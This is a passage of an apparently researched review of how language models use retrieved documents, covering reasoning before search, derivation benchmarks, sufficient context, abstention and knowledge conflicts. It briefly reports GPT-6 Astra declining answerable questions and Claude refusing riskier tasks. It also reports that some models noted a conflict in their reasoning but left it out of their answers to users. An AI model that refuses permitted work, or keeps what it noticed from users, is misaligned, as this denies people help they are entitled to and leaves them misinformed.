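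Yu, Kim and colleagues (2026), in *Knowledge Integration Decay in Search-Augmented Reasoning of Large Language Models*, tested whether the reasoning a model writes before a search makes its answer worse. They used 2WikiMultiHopQA, a set of questions that combine facts from several Wikipedia articles. Each model reasoned, searched once and then answered. The researchers varied how much the model wrote before the search and made sure the search always returned every document the question needed. All three models they tested, which have between 4 and 32 billion parameters, gave worse answers the longer they reasoned before searching.

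Their explanation involves attention, the weights that determine how much each earlier token influences the processing of the current one. For every token in the retrieved documents, they compared the total weight on the earlier reasoning with the total weight on the documents themselves:

interference = average over document tokens of log(weight on earlier reasoning / weight on the documents).

If a token's attention weights total 0.6 on the reasoning and 0.2 on the documents, it contributes log 3, or about 1.1. In the 4-billion-parameter model, interference rose sharply with the length of the reasoning. Some of that rise is automatic, because a longer text has more tokens to sum over.

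Moving the documents gives better evidence. Yu and colleagues used ordinary retrieval and placed the documents at the start of the prompt as well as after the reasoning, so that the model also processed them before its earlier reasoning. This raised the score of a 30-billion-parameter Qwen3 from 25.3 to 35.2 on two-step questions from MuSiQue, another set that requires several facts. Putting the documents only at the start gave 31.4. Printing them twice after the reasoning gave 26.6, so repetition explains little of the improvement.

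Attention may not be the whole explanation. A model that has reasoned at length may already have settled on an answer, which could bias how it interprets the documents. Showing it the documents first would also help with that problem. The 30-billion-parameter model may have had another problem as well, because it scored below the 4-billion-parameter model in all nine question categories with the ordinary search method. Unfinished or badly formatted answers could have contributed, since the score measures how closely the wording matches the reference answer.

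So reasoning can help a model recall what it stores while making it worse at using what it finds. For an agent on BrowseComp-Plus, the benefits of reasoning still outweigh any such loss. When gpt-oss-120b went from its lowest reasoning setting to its highest, the share of evidence documents it found rose from 22.5% to 52.6%, about 30 points, while its accuracy rose by 18 points. Part of the difference might be because the model used the evidence less well, but it might also be because the extra questions it found evidence for were harder.

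### Science problems whose documents do not state the answer

Once a model has the right page, a BrowseComp question usually takes little further work. *Retrieval-Infused Reasoning Sandbox* (Ying, Wang and colleagues, 2026) describes DeR2, a benchmark whose questions are designed to require much more work even with the right documents. Doctoral students chose theoretical papers published between 2023 and 2025 and turned each paper's main result into a question with a short answer. They listed the concepts needed to solve it, such as theorems, formulas and definitions. They then used the paper's references to find at least one relevant document for each concept, along with distractors on the same topic that contained none of the concepts. No document was allowed to state the answer, even in different words. Each question comes with about 6.5 documents on average.

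The students also tested each question's difficulty on a model without internet access, such as the May 2025 version of DeepSeek-R1. They kept a question only if the model failed all three attempts without the concepts, and succeeded at least once and failed at least once with them. The first rule was meant to exclude questions that models could answer from memory, and the second to exclude questions that were impossible even with the concepts or became trivial with them.

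The researchers then tested 14 models under four conditions. Scores are out of 100.

| The model gets | Average | Gemini 3 Pro | GPT-5.2 |
|---|---|---|---|
| The question only | 55.9 | 64.2 | 65.8 |
| The question and the needed concepts | 75.4 | 80.9 | 83.8 |
| The question and the relevant documents | 62.9 | 68.3 | 71.4 |
| The question, the relevant documents and distractors | 51.2 | 53.7 | 71.1 |

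The relevant documents helped all 14 models, by an average of 7 points. The list of concepts helped almost three times as much, although the documents contain the same concepts. Adding distractors to the documents lowered scores by an average of 11.7 points, more than the relevant documents had raised them. Twelve models then scored lower than they had with the question alone. The exceptions were GPT-5.2 and Gemini 3 Flash, which rose from 60.5 to 66.0.

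Ying and colleagues suggest that documents can make a model abandon reasoning that would have worked from memory and fail to build sound new reasoning from the text. The distractors are a more likely cause than documents in general, because the relevant documents raised every score when the model received them alone.

How a model chooses what to read may matter a great deal. The models used a tool to open files one at a time and could stop before opening them all. A model might have opened two distractors and stopped without seeing the relevant documents. This could help explain why Gemini 3 Flash scored 12 points higher than Gemini 3 Pro with the full set of documents, even though it scored lower in the other three conditions.

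### How the models failed

The researchers had ByteDance's Doubao model sort a sample of errors from five of the models into four categories: a missing concept, a misused concept, a mistake in reasoning, and a mistake in calculation or notation. An error could belong to more than one category. Missing concepts and mistakes in reasoning were by far the most common, and each was about as frequent with the full set of documents as with none.

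Doubao also listed the concepts that each model used in its reasoning. The models used 27.9% of the concepts that the students considered necessary when given only the question, 28.0% when given the relevant documents, and 68.6% when the prompt listed the concepts. The same five models scored 6.5 points higher with the documents than with the question alone, so the documents helped in some way, but apparently not by getting the models to use more of the necessary concepts.

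In one published failure, DeepSeek-V3.1 did not use the concepts listed in its prompt. The problem was to find how many equations a certain method in geometry produces for three given permutations (rearrangements of the numbers 1 to 4). The list described how the method builds its equations. DeepSeek-V3.1 named the right method but did not carry it out. Instead, it made up a rule and counted the places in each permutation where a number is followed by a smaller one. The permutations 2143, 3124 and 1423 have two, one and one such places, so it answered 4, but the correct answer is 7.

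The counts of error types are less reliable than the scores. The researchers report that they sampled 50 wrong answers for each model and condition and gave each answer at least one label. But when the models had the list of concepts, the labels add up to only about 22 per model. Either there were fewer wrong answers in that condition or the labelling was incomplete, so the categories are hard to compare across conditions.

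### Problems with the DeR2 scores

The students selected questions that a model could not answer without help, yet the 14 models averaged 55.9 on them unaided. This may be partly because newer models are stronger and some trained on the papers the questions came from. The selection test was also fairly weak. A model with a 30% chance of solving a question will fail three times in a row about a third of the time (0.7³ = 0.34), so many questions it could sometimes solve would have passed the test.

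The average of 55.9 also includes partial credit, so it does not mean that models solved more than half of the problems. Doubao graded each answer from 0 to 1 and could give a half to an answer that had the main idea but contained clear errors. A model could score 55 by getting 30 of 100 questions fully right and half credit on 50 others.

The grading may also have inflated the 75.4. The grader was given the list of needed concepts and instructed to reward reasoning that used them, so a model with the same list in its prompt could gain credit by repeating the expected terms. The grader, Doubao, was also one of the 14 models and graded its own answers, but this does not seem to have raised its scores much, since it came second to last without documents.

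More seriously, the models did not always see complete documents. If a text was longer than 30,000 characters, a program kept the first and last 15,000 and removed the middle, which is where derivations in theoretical papers tend to be. The program seems to have done this to each file as the model opened it, because the notice it inserted refers to a shortened "observation", a common term for what a tool returns.

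To answer a question about black holes in an alternative theory of gravity, Gemini 3 Pro opened a relevant paper but noted that the derivation was missing. It worked out a formula from a later section and gave the solution for a black hole without electric charge, while the reference answer includes a term for charge. The researchers concluded that the model had ignored the matter field mentioned in the question. But the question never says that this field is electromagnetic, so the model may have failed because of the missing text, the vague question or its own reasoning.

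If the program shortened each file separately, it did so both with and without distractors, so the missing text cannot easily explain why distractors lowered scores. The missing text could explain part of the 12.5-point gap between scores with the relevant documents and scores with the list of concepts, since the list was not shortened. That gap is therefore a poor measure of how well models extract ideas from complete papers.

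### Why lookup and derivation questions give different answers

Most of the work in answering a lookup question is finding the right page. The model uses stored knowledge to decide which clue to start with, which names to try and when to give up on a guess. Once the page is in the prompt, even GPT-4o can usually read off the answer. Strong and weak agents differ mainly in whether they find the documents that supply the missing information.

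On a derivation question, the model does most of the work after reading the documents, when it has to select premises from them, combine those premises and carry out the steps. In DeR2, models earned more than half of the available points from the question alone, and relevant documents added 7 points. Even with every needed concept in the prompt, models missed about a quarter of the points, which better search cannot recover.

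The list of concepts raised scores by almost 20 points, but how it did so is less clear. Some concepts come from recent papers and may have been new to the models. Others are standard, such as Maxwell's equations in the black hole problem, and any of these models could produce them on request. For the standard concepts, the list prompted the model to recall a fact or showed which of the many facts it had learned were relevant.

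The contrast between the benchmarks also comes from how researchers built them. Chen and colleagues kept a question only if people could answer it from the documents, which favours questions where the documents supply nearly everything. Ying and colleagues rejected any document that stated the answer, so the model always has some reasoning left to do. Many practical tasks need both documents and reasoning, because someone has to find a method and then adapt it to a case the source does not cover.

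## Right answers from documents that do not contain them

DeR2 excluded any document that stated the answer. Ordinary searches also often return documents that are on the right subject but lack the needed fact. If a model answers correctly anyway, the document may have elicited something the model had already stored. Joren, Zhang and colleagues (2024) found in *Sufficient Context* that strong models of the time correctly answered roughly a third to three-fifths of questions whose documents seemed to lack the answer.

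### When a text is sufficient

Joren and colleagues formally define a text as sufficient context for a question if and only if the question has a plausible answer given the information in the text. "Plausible" means of the right kind, such as a place for a question about a birthplace. The answer need not be true, so a text that gives the wrong birthplace still counts as sufficient. A rater can therefore judge whether a text is sufficient without knowing the right answer.

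The reader may combine facts but may not add links that the text leaves out. "Bob's mother was born in New York" does not establish where Bob was born, unless the text also states that his mother is Alice and that all of Alice's children were born in New York. Similarly, "Ali lives in Paris" does not establish which country Ali lives in, because there is also a Paris in Texas. The text becomes sufficient if it adds that Ali took the train from Paris to Marseille this weekend.

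A text can be closely related to a question and still not contain enough information to answer it. Rashtchian and Juan (2025), in *Deeper insights into retrieval augmented generation*, give the example of a question that asks which laboratory had the Room 404 that the "Page Not Found" error was named after. A text that explains why web pages go missing but never mentions CERN does not answer it.

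The researchers used Google's Gemini 1.5 Pro to label texts in bulk. They gave it instructions and one worked example, and had it break each question into steps before choosing a label. Its labels matched human labels in 93% of 115 cases, compared with 81% for a simple check of whether the text contained the right answer.

### How often models are right anyway

Joren and colleagues used Musique, HotpotQA and FreshQA. FreshQA contains questions about facts that change over time and comes with hand-picked web pages. The rater judged the text insufficient for 23% of FreshQA questions, 55.4% of Musique questions and just over half of HotpotQA questions. Each cell below gives the percentage of questions answered correctly, first with sufficient text and then with insufficient text.

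| Model | FreshQA | Musique | HotpotQA |
|---|---|---|---|
| Gemini 1.5 Pro | 89.1 / 41.2 | 83.4 / 49.5 | 67.5 / 49.4 |
| GPT-4o | 89.1 / 44.1 | 83.4 / 61.4 | 71.9 / 59.5 |
| Claude 3.5 Sonnet | 73.1 / 33.3 | 74.0 / 40.4 | 66.7 / 38.3 |
| Gemma 2 27B | 27.5 / 6.9 | 23.3 / 10.1 | 64.1 / 37.9 |

The paper gives the range for strong models with insufficient text as 35–62%, although the figures in its table run from 33% to 61%.

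The figures are much lower with human labels. People judged the text insufficient in 52 of the 115 cases, and on those the models were right only 8–23% of the time. GPT-4o did best, with 12 right answers, and Gemini 1.5 Pro got 5. These cases came mostly from other question sets and were deliberately difficult, so they are only loosely comparable with the earlier ones. But *Rethinking Agentic RAG* (2026) also found a low rate. It removed the supporting passages for 400 questions from each of three sets, and two search systems still answered roughly a tenth of them correctly.

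### Wrong answers instead of "I don't know"

A model that lacks both the evidence and the knowledge should abstain. On the 52 human-labelled cases, models abstained 50–73% of the time and gave wrong answers 15–40% of the time. On the larger sets, they often gave more wrong answers than abstentions. Rashtchian and Juan report that Gemma answered 10.2% of questions wrongly when given no text and 66.1% when given insufficient text.

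Retrieval made the models less likely to abstain. Claude 3.5 Sonnet declined to answer 84.1% of questions without documents and 52% with them. Gemini 1.5 Pro's rate fell from 100% to 18.6%, while GPT-4o's hardly changed. Joren and colleagues suspect that any added text makes a model more confident.

The prompt may also have contributed. The version used with documents instructed models to end with "The answer is:" and did not mention the option of saying "I don't know". The prompts for a smaller model, Mistral 7B, included that option both with and without documents. With documents, its abstention rate fell from 29.8% to 11.8% on Musique but rose from 7.6% to 9.2% on HotpotQA.

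Training did not fix the problem. After the researchers trained Mistral on 2,000 Musique questions, with 400 of the answers replaced by "I don't know", it abstained on only 1–2% of test questions. They had more success with a separate classifier that used the model's stated confidence and the sufficiency label to decide when to withhold an answer. This raised accuracy on the questions that models answered by 2–10%.

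Results for later models are mixed. *AbstentionBench* (Kirichenko, Ibrahim and colleagues, 2025) found that training models to reason made them abstain 24% less on average. *DeclineCraft* (2026), however, found that retrieval made models better at declining unanswerable questions. Gemini 3 Flash correctly declined 3.7% of them without documents and 71.3% with one round of retrieval. GPT-5 mini rose from 43.0% to 70.3% with one round, but only to 52.7% when it could search repeatedly.

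Some of the newest models decline to answer too often. *EarthRecord* (2026) tested models on satellite images, and ten models declined in at least 30 of 36 runs where the evidence was missing. But GPT-6 Astra also declined in 38.8% of runs on answerable questions about recognising things in the images, usually without opening an image. It declined 25 of these questions in all three attempts, though Claude Opus 5.5 got 12 of the 25 right every time.

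### How incomplete text can help

Joren and colleagues examined the right answers that models gave with insufficient text and sorted them into eight types.

- Yes-or-no questions, such as whether there is a total eclipse in the United States this year. A guess has a 50% chance.
- Questions with few options, such as whether Chvrches or Goodbye Mr. Mackenzie has more members.
- Questions with a link the model can infer. One asks who first voiced the character whose series includes *Mickey's Safari in Letterland*. The text calls this a video game and says that Walt Disney voiced Mickey Mouse, but the model has to infer that the game belongs to the Mickey Mouse series.
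- Questions with a fact the model can recall. One asks which role the star of *Claudine's Return* played in *Married... with Children*. The text lists actresses but not their roles in the series.
- Questions with many steps, such as how many cyclists have won all three women's equivalents of the Grand Tours in one year. The model has to cross-check lists of races and winners.
- Ambiguous questions. One asks for the spouse of a cast member of *King of the Mountain* without specifying which one, so the model has to guess whom the questioner means.
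- Mistakes by the rater or by the model that graded the answers.
- Questions the model can answer without any text.

The researchers think the last type explains most of the right answers. But some right answers remained after they removed every question the model had answered correctly closed-book. They do not report how many remained or how common each type was.

The two-way label also puts texts that lack one easy link in the same "insufficient" group as texts that lack everything. *When the Knowledge Runs Out* (2026) describes a newer benchmark with five levels of evidence, including partial support from which a reader can still infer the answer.

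### Testing the argument for eliciting

The remaining cases suggest a simple argument:

1. The text did not contain the answer.
2. The model failed without the text.
3. Therefore the text brought out something the model had stored.

Labelling errors weaken the first premise. Joren and colleagues used Musique's "answerable" questions, each with 20 supporting snippets, yet the rater found the snippets insufficient for more than half of the questions. The rater may have missed answers that a reader has to piece together, or the snippets may leave out small links, as in the example of Bob's mother.

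Such errors would have to be very common to explain the whole result. Suppose GPT-4o gets 83% right with sufficient text, as on Musique, and 23% right with insufficient text, as on the human-labelled cases. It would then score 61% on the texts labelled insufficient only if nearly two-thirds of those texts were actually sufficient.

An earlier check by hand did find many errors of this kind. In *Making Retrieval-Augmented Language Models Robust to Irrelevant Context*, Yoran, Wolfson and colleagues (2023) read 25 cases from each question set in which Llama-2-13B answered correctly with retrieval but a small classifier judged that the text did not support the answer. The classifier was wrong in about half of these cases. In at least a third of the rest, the model had produced a correct answer or intermediate step that the text did not directly support. So perhaps one case in six is possible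 evidence for eliciting.

*From Crawled to Published* (2025) found something similar when a search missed part of the evidence that annotators had marked as necessary. The system still answered 34 of 100 questions correctly, but the answer appeared somewhere in the retrieved text for 26 of those 34.

The second premise is unreliable if it rests on a single closed-book attempt. Suppose a model has a 40% chance of answering a question correctly on each attempt, with or without the text. Among 100 such questions, it will fail without the text and then succeed with it on about 24 (0.6 × 0.4), and a researcher would wrongly credit the text for those answers. About 24 others would change from right to wrong, but a researcher who looks only at closed-book failures would miss them.

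Even meaningless text can change a model's answers. In *The Illusion of Robustness*, Zhang, Koyejo and Yang (2026) put about 10,000 tokens of made-up words before each question and collected 20 answers per question with the words and 20 without. They measured how much each question's accuracy changed in either direction, averaged the changes, and subtracted the amount that random sampling would produce. On SimpleQA, GPT-5.5's overall accuracy fell by 0.9 points, but its accuracy on individual questions changed by an average of 2.4 points. On GPQA, the made-up words raised Gemini 3.1 Flash-Lite's overall accuracy by 8.5 points. If a researcher had seen a gain like this with related documents and compared it only with a closed-book run, they could have concluded that the documents brought out reasoning the model already had.

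A closed-book failure can also be a refusal. Gemini 1.5 Pro declined every FreshQA question when it had no documents, so all 42 questions it answered correctly with insufficient text count as closed-book failures. It may have known many of those answers and declined because they change over time. *Failure Modes in Multi-Hop QA* (2026) reports near-zero scores on Musique without documents as evidence that models rely on the text. But most of the models had answered "Unanswerable", which does not show what they would have said if required to answer.

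Even if both premises are true, the conclusion does not follow, because the text may only have prompted a guess. A model that declines yes-or-no questions without documents, but guesses when it has some, will get about half of them right. Models can also guess the answers to some open questions. *DeclineCraft* includes questions based on pages that appeared after GPT-OSS 120B's training data ended, and the model still scored 19.8% on them without retrieval. It must have guessed, inferred the answers or known older facts that the new pages repeated. A related text can make guessing easier by narrowing the options. *CLADE* (2026), for example, studies pages that name a genus or family but not the answer.

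The text may also have supplied half of what the model needed to reach the answer, as in the BrowseComp question about Idaho's state bird. In the question about *Claudine's Return*, the text can supply the name Christina Applegate, and the model can then recall that she played Kelly Bundy. But if the model can already name the film's star and recall that Applegate played Kelly Bundy when asked separately, and fails only the combined question, the text helped it connect facts it already had.

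### The control that would settle it

A good test would ask each question with no text, with related text that people have checked does not give the answer, and with unrelated text of the same length. It would sample many answers, allow the same amount of thinking in each condition, and exclude questions with only a few possible answers. The prompt would also have to let the model use its memory, since *In RAG We Trust?* (2026) found that a model told to answer only from its passages declined every question when those passages were off topic.

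This would still not distinguish eliciting stored facts from better guessing. Researchers would also have to compare how much related text helps with facts the model stores and with similar facts it cannot have stored, such as events after its training ended. If the text helps equally with both, it is probably narrowing the options or supplying premises. If it helps much more with stored facts, eliciting is the better explanation.

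No study from 2025 or 2026 appears to have run this full test with retrieved documents. Gekhman and colleagues came closest by comparing related facts with filler of similar length over many samples, but Gemini-2.5-Flash wrote those facts itself.

In *From Storage to Access*, Ying and colleagues used retrieved facts that did not contain the answer. Qwen2.5-7B scored 27.6% on 2WikiMultiHopQA with these facts and 24.2% without them. In both conditions, it first wrote its own connecting facts. After training, it scored 36.2% with the retrieved facts and 30.1% without them. The gains of about 3 and 6 points with retrieved facts are what we would expect if search brings out reasoning the model already has, but the study had no filler condition, and the retrieved facts could have supplied missing premises.

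Other studies have used parts of the design. *REALHOP* (2026) removes evidence from a text and, as a control, removes a similar amount of background material instead. Zhang and colleagues combined unrelated text with repeated sampling on models as recent as GPT-5.5. None of these studies compares stored facts with facts the model cannot have stored. The nanochat models would allow that comparison because their training text is public, and the encoding prompts from *Empty Shelves or Lost Keys?* could identify stored facts in larger models.

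## When a document contradicts what the model learned

The texts in the previous section left out the answer, but a retrieved page can also give a different answer from the one a model has stored. Sometimes the page is right, as when a model that learned that Argentina are the men's football world champions reads that Spain beat them in the 2026 final (Fouilhé, Asher and Muller, 2026, *Memory vs. Context?*). Other times the page is wrong, either by mistake or because someone has planted false information in it.

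Longpre, Perisetla and colleagues (2021), in *Entity-Based Knowledge Conflicts in Question Answering*, studied conflicts between a document and the model's memory. Documents can also contradict each other, which is a separate problem because it can arise even when the model has stored no answer. *Who's Who* (2024) builds questions from Wikipedia pages about different people with the same name, so two pages can give different dates of birth and both be correct.

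Giving a model a document that contradicts what it learned is a clear test of whether documents can supply answers. If the document contains an invented answer and the model repeats it, the answer almost certainly came from the document, because the model is unlikely to have learned it in training.

### Two studies with opposite results

Longpre and colleagues took questions from Natural Questions, found passages that contained the answer, and replaced every mention of it with another name of the same type. In one passage, the United States declared war on Taiwan in 1917 instead of Germany. Asked whom the United States fought in the First World War, the model still answered "Germany". The researchers looked only at questions that the model had answered correctly with the original passage, and calculated

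memorization ratio = original answers / (original answers + substituted answers).

For a version of Google's T5 trained on Natural Questions, the ratio was 29.5% on questions from its training set and 1.5% on new questions whose answers had never appeared there. The ratio also rose with model size. On familiar answers, it was under 15% for the smallest model and at least 50% for the largest, which had 11 billion parameters. *Three Regimes of Context-Parametric Conflict* (Jeripity Venkata, 2026) summarises the study as finding that models ignored the document about 47% of the time, but that single figure leaves out the wide variation between models and between types of question.

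Two years later, *Adaptive Chameleon or Stubborn Sloth* (Xie, Zhang and colleagues, 2023) found almost the reverse. The researchers asked each model a question and had it write a background passage supporting its answer. ChatGPT then wrote a fluent passage supporting a different answer. The researchers dropped any question on which the model changed its answer after reading its own passage, since its first answer could not have been firm. When each model read only two passages, both contradicting its answer to a PopQA question, ChatGPT kept its answer 3.7% of the time and GPT-4 8.9%. ChatGPT's result matches the 96% rate of following the document that Jeripity Venkata cites.

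Some of these passages were true. ChatGPT's stored answer for the producer of the film *The Cardinal* was Martin Ransohoff, and the contradicting passage correctly named Otto Preminger.

The main difference between the studies seems to be how coherent the text is. Xie and colleagues tested both kinds of passage on the same models, and the models mostly kept their stored answers when the passage had swapped names. One such passage called London "USA's capital" and placed the Washington Monument there, and ChatGPT still answered "Washington D.C." A swapped passage often contains clues to the original answer, which may help the model recall it. *Studying Large Language Model Behaviors Under Context-Memory Conflicts With Real Documents* (2024) found that even a brief mention of a model's wrong stored answer made the model more likely to keep it, although the passage gave the right one. In one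 example, the researchers added the words "Unrelated text: talkSPORT" after a passage about which radio station would broadcast a match, where talkSPORT was the wrong stored answer.

Training and instructions also contributed. Longpre and colleagues trained their models on retrieved passages, some of which did not contain the answer. Models trained with worse retrieval were more likely to disregard passages later, presumably because they had learned that passages were unreliable. Xie and colleagues instructed their models to answer from the evidence provided, which accounts for some of the 96%.

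When Xie and colleagues gave GPT-4 one passage supporting its own answer and one contradicting it, it kept its answer 65.4% of the time, which they describe as confirmation bias. The evidence for ChatGPT is weaker, since it kept its answer only 43.0% of the time with one passage on each side, though 63.3% with two on each side.

### Right documents and wrong ones

If a test uses only false documents, a model can score well by ignoring everything it reads. Wu, Wu and Zou (2024) therefore tested in *ClashEval* whether models could accept correct documents and reject incorrect ones. They wrote 1,294 questions about drug doses, news, Olympic records, dates, names and places. They changed the answer in each source text by varying amounts. A number might become a tenth or ten times its true value, and a name might become a similar real name or an absurd one.

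The table gives the percentage of questions on which each model adopted the document's answer.

| Model | Only the document was right | Only the model's own answer was right |
|---|---|---|
| Claude Opus | 90.1 | 31.3 |
| Gemini 1.5 | 86.0 | 49.0 |
| GPT-4o | 90.3 | 60.8 |
| GPT-3.5 | 84.1 | 62.6 |

GPT-4o and Claude Opus accepted correct documents equally often, but GPT-4o accepted almost twice as many incorrect ones. A model can therefore get better at rejecting incorrect documents without accepting fewer correct ones.

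Models were more likely to reject a value that was far from their own answer. GPT-4o's own answer for the maximum daily dose of olanzapine, a drug for agitation, was 20 mg. It accepted documents that gave the correct dose of 30 mg or a dose of 45 mg, which was 50% too high, but kept its answer of 20 mg when the document gave 3, 12 or 300 mg. Models also adopted the document's answer more often when they had assigned a low probability to their own.

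Not all the questions are sound. The reference answer for the men's 10,000-metre speed skating record is 49.45 seconds, which would require a speed of more than 700 kilometres an hour. The models are all from 2024 or earlier, so the percentages are out of date.

### One question under five prompts

Jeripity Venkata tested newer models and argues that earlier studies disagreed partly because they used three different situations. In the first, the model gets only a document that contradicts what it learned. In the second, the prompt also contains the model's own answer. In the third, the prompt specifies which source to trust.

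The experiment used 450 PopQA questions, divided equally among obscure, middling and popular subjects. For each question, a program picked a wrong answer of the same type and put it into a one-sentence "document". The study made 9,970 calls to five models, including calls with no document to see how each model answered unaided.

One question asks who directed the obscure film *Supercock*. The stored answer is Gus Trikonis, and the false sentence is "The director of Supercock is David Nutter." The prompts were:

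- A: the false sentence, followed by the question.
- B: a reminder that the model had said "Gus Trikonis", followed by the false sentence and the question.
- C: a conversation in which the model has already answered "Gus Trikonis", followed by a notice that a new source disagrees, the false sentence and the question again.
- D: an instruction to answer only from the document, with the false sentence and the question.
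- E: an instruction to answer from its own knowledge, a warning that the document may contain errors, and then the false sentence and the question.

The table shows the percentage of questions on which each model gave the false answer. D and E used a sample of 100 questions.

| Prompt | Claude Sonnet 4.6 | GPT-5.5 | Gemini 2.5 Flash | Llama 4 Maverick | DeepSeek V3 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| A | 99.1 | 98.4 | 97.6 | 84.7 | 96.0 |
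| B | 94.2 | 98.2 | 97.1 | 70.0 | 80.2 |
| C | 85.1 | 84.0 | 96.0 | 72.5 | 53.4 |
| D | 100 | 100 | 100 | 100 | 100 |
| E | 7.6 | 6.1 | 11.8 | 50.6 | 70.8 |

With prompt A, a single unsupported sentence changed nearly every answer. Claude followed it on all 150 obscure subjects and on 98.7% of the popular ones. So it doesn't take a long, persuasive passage to override a recent model's stored answer, at least when nothing else in the prompt supports that answer.

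Most models were more resistant to the false answer when they had already answered the question, especially on popular subjects. With prompt C, GPT-5.5 gave the false answer for 94.6% of obscure subjects and 71.0% of popular ones. For Llama, the figures were 84.6% and 53.8%. Gemini hardly changed. DeepSeek's overall figure is low partly because it hedged in about a quarter of these conversations, giving neither answer.

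The instructions had the largest effect. In the *Supercock* example, Claude named David Nutter with prompt D and Gus Trikonis with prompt E, although both prompts contained the same false sentence. Gemini had seemed unable to contradict the document with prompts A to C, but with prompt E it gave the false answer only 11.8% of the time. It could still recall the answers it had learned, but had followed the document by default.

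Many of the answers that models dropped in favor of the document's were already wrong. Without a document, GPT-5.5 answered 62% of the questions correctly and DeepSeek 40%. Following the document is reasonable when a model can't name a film's director without it. But with prompt B, GPT-5.5 followed the false sentence on 98.2% of the questions it had answered correctly by itself, almost the same as the 98.3% for those it had got wrong. Llama followed it less often when its own answer had been correct (56.6%) than when it had been wrong (83.0%).

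The study has a single author. Its documents are one sentence long, so it did not directly test the effect of fluent text. Some of the false answers were impossible, such as one that named an Assyrian king from about 1800 BCE as the father of the American politician Rand Paul. A program scored the replies by searching for matching strings of at least six characters. This method can miss short surnames and may misjudge a reply that mentions both the true and the false name.

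Jeripity Venkata attributes the change to the model having stated its answer, but prompt C also includes a notice that a new source disagrees, and this notice alone might make the model more careful. Showing that stating the answer caused the change would require testing a version of prompt C without the notice.

### Newer models and longer documents

Luo, Rath and colleagues (2026), in *Choosing a Side is not Enough*, avoided some of these problems. They took multiple-choice questions in psychology, economics and health from MMLU-Pro and kept 86 that each of their five models answered correctly at least 80% of the time. A language model then wrote an encyclopedia-style article supporting a plausible wrong option. Because the models reliably knew the right answers, a switch to the wrong one meant the article had displaced correct knowledge.

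The models included GPT-5.4, Claude Sonnet 5 and Gemini 3.5 Flash. Overall, they chose the article's answer in most cases, and more often than on older tests of knowledge conflict. FaithEval was the exception among the older tests, as models usually rejected its claims, which plainly contradict common knowledge. GPT-5.4 and Claude kept their own answers most often.

Only about a third of responses mentioned that the document conflicted with what the model had learned. For every model, these responses were much more likely than the others to give the right answer. With Gemini and the two openly available models, the conflict often appeared in the reasoning but not in the explanation given to the user.

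Luo and colleagues also put the articles into realistic tasks, such as drafting a public leaflet. Claude often refused the riskier tasks, while GPT-5.4 usually did the work and corrected the claim. All the models were worse at flagging plausible errors. They flagged nearly all of the least plausible documents but only about a quarter of the most plausible ones.

### What decides which source wins

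Fouilhé and colleagues tested 31 openly available models in September 2026 with prompts such as "The capital of Poland is London. Q: What is the capital of Poland? A:". Most of their questions were about capitals, and the rest were about athletes, authors, companies and languages.

Larger models tended to keep the stored answer more often, as Longpre and colleagues had found. This is partly because larger models store more facts. Small models almost always followed false statements about who wrote a book, but many of them could not name the author without the statement either, so they had no stored answer to keep.

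The popularity of the subject had a less consistent effect. In 17 of the 31 models, the model was clearly more likely to keep its stored capital for countries whose names occur more often in ordinary text. Qwen3-32B, the largest model tested, showed no such effect. Fouilhé and colleagues suggest that a model trained on enough text may store even rare facts firmly. They also acknowledge that their word counts may not match the model's training data.

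The wording of the prompt sometimes mattered more than either. Replacing the question-and-answer format with "Of course, the capital of Poland is" could change how often a model gave the stored answer by up to 95 percentage points. Training after the initial stage made Qwen3 models give the stored answer 12.7 points less often on average than their base models, while the instruction-trained Ministral models gave it 20.9 points more often than theirs.

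Replacing the single false sentence with a fluent passage of about 120 tokens made every model more likely to follow the document. The median increase was 19 points, which supports Xie and colleagues' explanation of their own results.

Whether a model follows a document over its training also depends on the type of task. Bae, Churchwell and colleagues (2025), in *That's Deprecated!*, tested three Llama 3 models with 1 to 8 billion parameters. The models mostly kept their stored answers about capitals but mostly accepted false statements about Olympic winners, a topic they had probably seen less often in training. In programming tasks, when told in the prompt that a function they had just used was out of date, they usually used it again. So a model may accept a new fact from a document but fail to act on a new instruction about code.

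These results make it risky to say that a model generally keeps to what it learned or generally follows the document. The same model can do either, depending on the question and how the prompt presents it.

### How the two answers compete inside a model

Each layer of a language model contains several attention heads, which carry information from earlier tokens to later ones. *Cutting Off the Head Ends the Conflict* (2024) proposed that some heads in the later layers promote the stored answer ("memory heads") and others promote the answer in the prompt ("context heads"). It reported that disabling context heads increased models' use of memory by 44.0%, and disabling memory heads increased their use of the prompt by 38.5%.

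However, heads do not have fixed roles. Li, Chen and Tong (2025), in *Taming Knowledge Conflicts in Language Models*, switched off individual heads in the small model Gemma-2B while it answered questions about capitals. They used one-sentence contradictions to pick the four heads with the largest effects. When they replaced the sentences with fluent passages, two of the four heads had the opposite effect. Switching off one of these two raised the probability of the document's answer by 0.13 with a sentence but lowered it by 0.17 with a passage.

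The effects of changing individual heads were also not additive. With fluent false passages, the right answer had a probability of 0.03 before any changes. The best single change raised it to 0.12 and the best three together raised it to 0.24, but the best ten together raised it only to 0.14. Li and colleagues conclude that what a head does depends on the information it receives from earlier layers, so changing one head can alter the effect of another.

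The stored answer and the document's answer seem to compete late in processing. Fouilhé and colleagues estimated the probability of each answer at every layer and found that the two separated clearly only in the second half of the layers. Wang, Ren and colleagues (2025), in *Unveiling Knowledge Utilization Mechanisms in LLM-based Retrieval-Augmented Generation*, also found competition in the deep layers. They could shift a model's preference toward one source by switching off neurons associated with the other.

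Lou, Hu and colleagues (2026), in *Which Knowledge Should LLMs Trust?*, found a simpler, three-step method for controlling whether a model follows a document or what it learned. They asked the model questions such as "What is the capital of France?", both alone and after the sentence "The capital of France is Lyon."

1. Record the model's internal state, a long list of numbers, at the last token of each prompt. Average these states separately for prompts with and without the contradiction.
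2. Subtract one average from the other: v = average without the contradiction − average with it. This gives a direction that points towards stored knowledge.
3. When the model reads a new contradiction, change its state h to h + αv. A positive α pushes the model towards its stored answer, and a negative one pushes it towards the document.

When names in a passage were swapped, four models with 7 to 9 billion parameters still gave the answer they had learned on 33–47% of questions without any intervention. A positive push along one direction raised this from 32.8% to 80.9% in Gemma-2-9B, but only from 46.5% to 54.6% in Qwen3-8B. A negative push along the same direction helped models use retrieved documents and follow rules in other tasks.

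This shows that researchers can change the choice by adjusting a single quantity, but not that models normally settle conflicts this way. Bae and colleagues found less evidence of a general mechanism. They trained a probe on factual questions to predict which source a model's answer would follow. On programming tasks, the probe was 80.65% accurate at its best layer but close to chance at most other layers.

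### Text that hides a known answer

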